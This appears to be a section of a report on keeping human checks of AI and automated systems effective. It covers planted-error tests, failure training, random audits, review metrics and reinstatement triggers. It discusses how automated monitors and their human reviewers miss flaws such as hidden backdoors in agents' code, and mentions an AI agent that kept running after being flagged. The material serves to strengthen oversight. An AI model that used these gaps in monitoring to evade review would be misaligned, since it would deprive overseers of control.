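Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags. This makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and produces a score for each screener.

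Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get prohibited items through the checkpoints in their bags. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Compared with the average pass rate of 79 per cent, that would mean a rate of about 85 per cent.

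This is good evidence that planted errors can distinguish better checkers from worse ones in a real workplace. It does not show that planting errors makes people more alert, because all the screeners worked with fictional threats. Screeners also caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images look artificial, which could undermine the method. An organisation can use the scores to compare people or follow a trend, but someone who catches 90 per cent of planted errors may not catch 90 per cent of real ones.

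A dependable score takes many planted errors. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

At the airport, about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By this formula, 10 planted errors would give only about 0.19, so most of the difference between two people's scores would be due to luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, which would take about 170 planted errors, or more than three years at one a week. A small office can pool its results instead. If a team catches 60 per cent of 200 planted errors, its true detection rate for such errors is probably between 53 and 67 per cent.

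Planted errors must also be hard enough to find. As average detection at the airport rose above 90 per cent, the number of fictional threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise reused images. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The AI models found the first set immediately, so the test needed subtler errors, such as a missing sentence about how a study had calculated its main outcome. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses errors at three levels of severity and adds clean copies of each paper to measure false alarms. The same design would suit tests of human reviewers.

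AI companies could test their own staff in this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose that a company hide flaws, such as a code change with a secret backdoor, among its AI agents' work and count how many get past both its automated monitors and its people. They report that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used a similar method, but on paid testers instead of the company's safety reviewers. American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose known results are withheld from their staff.

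Planting errors takes time, both to make them realistic and to review them. Somebody must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before those errors do harm. Reviewers may perform better than usual when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. Airport screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no fictional threat, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep covert tests as well.

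### Training on failures

Experiencing a failure seems to work better than hearing a warning about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during their hour of training, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults.

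In the test that followed, 80 per cent of the students who had only received a warning failed to notice the first missed alarm, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already experienced missed alarms. For the second missed alarm, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, presumably because the warned group had by then experienced one too. Each percentage comes from about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

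The lesson did not extend to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information that proved it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, false diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. Training therefore has to cover each way a system fails, which is difficult with AI agents that can fail in ways nobody has listed.

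*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, which fits the result for false diagnoses better than the result for missed alarms. More recently, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias at the US Military Academy at West Point than among the general public, and presents this as initial evidence that training helps. But West Point selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

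Bahner and colleagues tested people on the same day as the training, so their experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people seemed to relax again after a single correct task. An organisation would probably have to repeat the training, ideally in a simulator, because making a live system fail on purpose could hurt someone.

### Regular work without the AI

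People who regularly do a whole task themselves keep practising the judgement that checking requires. The evidence comes from real workplaces but is indirect. The Japanese colonoscopy doctors who did part of their work without AI showed no loss of skill, and airline pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand. Neither study assigned the amount of manual work at random, so the results could partly reflect differences in motivation or other training.

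The type of practice matters too. More steering practice would not have helped the Boeing 747 pilots who flew fairly well by hand but struggled to navigate without the flight computer. Similarly, people who check AI-written code probably gain more from tracing unfamiliar faults than from writing routine code by hand.

Practice can take little extra time. A reviewer who handles 2,000 cases a year and does 5 per cent of them by hand gets 100 practice cases. If each takes 15 minutes longer than usual, the practice adds 25 hours a year.

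If people do worse without the AI, patients or customers may suffer more harm. Where the work can wait, the organisation can avoid much of this harm by running the AI after the person has finished and investigating any disagreement. That would work for a mammogram or a tax return, but pilots need a simulator to practise for an emergency.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A person who has already reached a conclusion has something to compare with the AI's answer. An online experiment with 199 people tested this idea before Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) published *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time.

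Some people saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. Others used a design meant to make them think first: they had to decide before seeing the answer, ask to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| Condition | Chose the right ingredient to replace |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| AI's answer and explanation shown at once | 8% |
| Designs that made people think first | 27% |

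The designs helped people resist bad advice, but people using them still did much worse than people who had received no advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the designs did not improve accuracy over showing the answer immediately. People also rated these designs as more complex, and resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The table combines three designs, so it does not isolate the effect of judging first.

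Ghosh and colleagues tested a related method with current AI assistance. They showed 214 people plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, and planted one error in each of three plans. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

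People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered what-if questions. Users found the what-if questions more helpful, though, so staff preference is a poor basis for choosing a design. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had no extra questions, so the experiment is weak evidence that such questions help. Only 45 people completed the assumptions version, compared with 60 in the group without questions, and if the least patient had dropped out, those who remained would look more careful. The participants also saw the AI's work before they answered the questions, so the experiment tested forced reflection rather than making a judgement before seeing the AI's work.

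Judging every case first also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save. An organisation could reserve it for risky cases, or for a random sample that also serves as practice. It should also make it easy to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

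These experiments may exaggerate how badly professionals would do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used specialists on tasks that suited their expertise, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with little stake in the task. Specialists may therefore have less automation bias for these designs to correct. The Swedish mammography trial had radiologists judge before seeing the AI's marks, but did not compare this with showing the marks from the start.

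### Random audits

In a random audit, somebody carefully checks a sample of cases chosen by chance. Suppose a system makes errors in 0.5 per cent of cases, and an organisation wants to know if the rate rises to 2 per cent. Auditors check 600 cases and raise the alarm if they find at least seven errors. The number of errors they should expect to find is:

λ = 600 × error rate × share of errors noticed

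The chance of finding at least seven is approximately:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁶/6!)

If the auditors notice every error, they should expect to find 3 errors at the normal rate and 12 after the rise. The formula then gives about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 95 per cent chance of catching the rise. The table shows how these chances change if the auditors miss some errors.

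| Share of errors auditors notice | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 95% |
| 80% | 1% | 84% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 58% |
| 40% | Under 0.1% | 21% |

The audit therefore depends on people keeping the skill to recognise errors. An organisation whose auditors notice 60 per cent of errors can restore the original odds by checking 1,000 cases instead of 600. At €20 a case, the extra 400 cases would cost €8,000 per audit. Alternatively, the organisation can raise the alarm at five errors, which gives an 84 per cent chance of catching the rise and about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm. To choose the right adjustment, it must know what share of errors its auditors miss. Planting errors among the cases can help it estimate this. Neither adjustment helps if the auditors cannot recognise the new errors at all.

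Audits can also be slow. An organisation that handles 10,000 cases a year and audits 6 per cent of them takes a year to audit 600. If the error rate rose at the start of that year, the system would make 150 extra errors before the audit was complete. An organisation with enough cases to audit 600 every month would detect the rise much sooner, but would have a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

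Checking only suspicious cases is not a substitute for checking a random sample. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those. This is a sensible way to look for trouble, but reviewers cannot learn from it how much the monitors miss, because they see only flagged records. A random sample would also include unflagged records, although a sample of 600 would probably not include a very rare disaster. Planted errors are better for testing whether reviewers would recognise one.

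### What to measure

Many organisations can easily count how often reviewers override an AI system, but teams with the same override rate can be in very different situations. In this illustration, each team reviews 10,000 cases and overrides the system 100 times.

| Team | System errors | Errors corrected | Right answers changed to wrong ones | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
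| B | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

All three teams override 1 per cent of the system's answers, but team A's check works perfectly, team B's misses most errors, and team C's makes the results worse. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A target for the override rate would not help, since staff could meet it by overriding good answers.

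Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, which means distinguishing real signs of trouble from harmless ones. Tests with both planted errors and clean cases can measure this ability. If H is the share of planted errors a reviewer catches and F is the share of clean cases the reviewer wrongly flags, a standard measure is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and flags 2 per cent of clean cases scores about 2.3, while one who catches 80 per cent but flags 20 per cent of clean cases scores about 1.7. The second reviewer catches more errors mainly by objecting more often. An organisation might still prefer that reviewer if a missed error did far more damage than a false alarm.

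Organisations also need to measure unaided performance before and after they introduce a system. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students did better while practising with generative AI but 17 per cent worse than their peers in an exam without it.

Time per review is easier to collect and can serve as a warning. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on decisions that take several minutes to examine, they cannot be checking them properly. Long review times are less informative, because the reviewer may be distracted or looking at the wrong thing. Managers should also check whether their targets cause the haste, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

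Recorded reasons can reveal problems that counts don't show. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion followed racial patterns even when risk scores were identical. The state did not require judges to explain those choices in a form others could assess, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. Written reasons take time and can become a formality too, but an auditor can at least test them against the evidence.

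### Reinstatement triggers

A reinstatement trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a withdrawn human check to be restored. Without one, managers who have grown used to the savings may explain away a measured rise in errors or wait for more evidence.

Lumbroso argues that every consequential decision should come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that an outsider can test. For example, the record of a decision to stop having doctors approve each prescription renewal in advance might state that they will resume if an audit of 600 renewals finds seven errors. Lumbroso's examples are mainly personal software projects, so this is more a proposal than a tested safeguard. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after repeated blocked actions, which shows that a company can build a trigger into a product, but not that the trigger catches problems in time.

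Organisations can also add triggers that do not depend on anyone noticing the system's errors. For example, they could resume full review whenever the supplier replaces the AI model, and continue it until the new version has handled a set number of cases without a serious failure. Another trigger could be a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

The organisation also needs enough people to restore the check. If it has kept only enough staff to audit 600 of its 10,000 cases a year, reviewing every case would take nearly 17 times as much work. It may be more realistic for the trigger to stop the system, or limit it to the number of cases the remaining staff can review. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident at an AI company that produces 5,000 warnings. People reviewing 50 a week would need almost two years to clear the backlog, although they would presumably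 work faster in an emergency.

People can start reviewing a problem promptly and still take a long time to stop it. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. An organisation could look for such delays by setting off its trigger in a drill and timing how long staff take to stop the system or resume checking its work.
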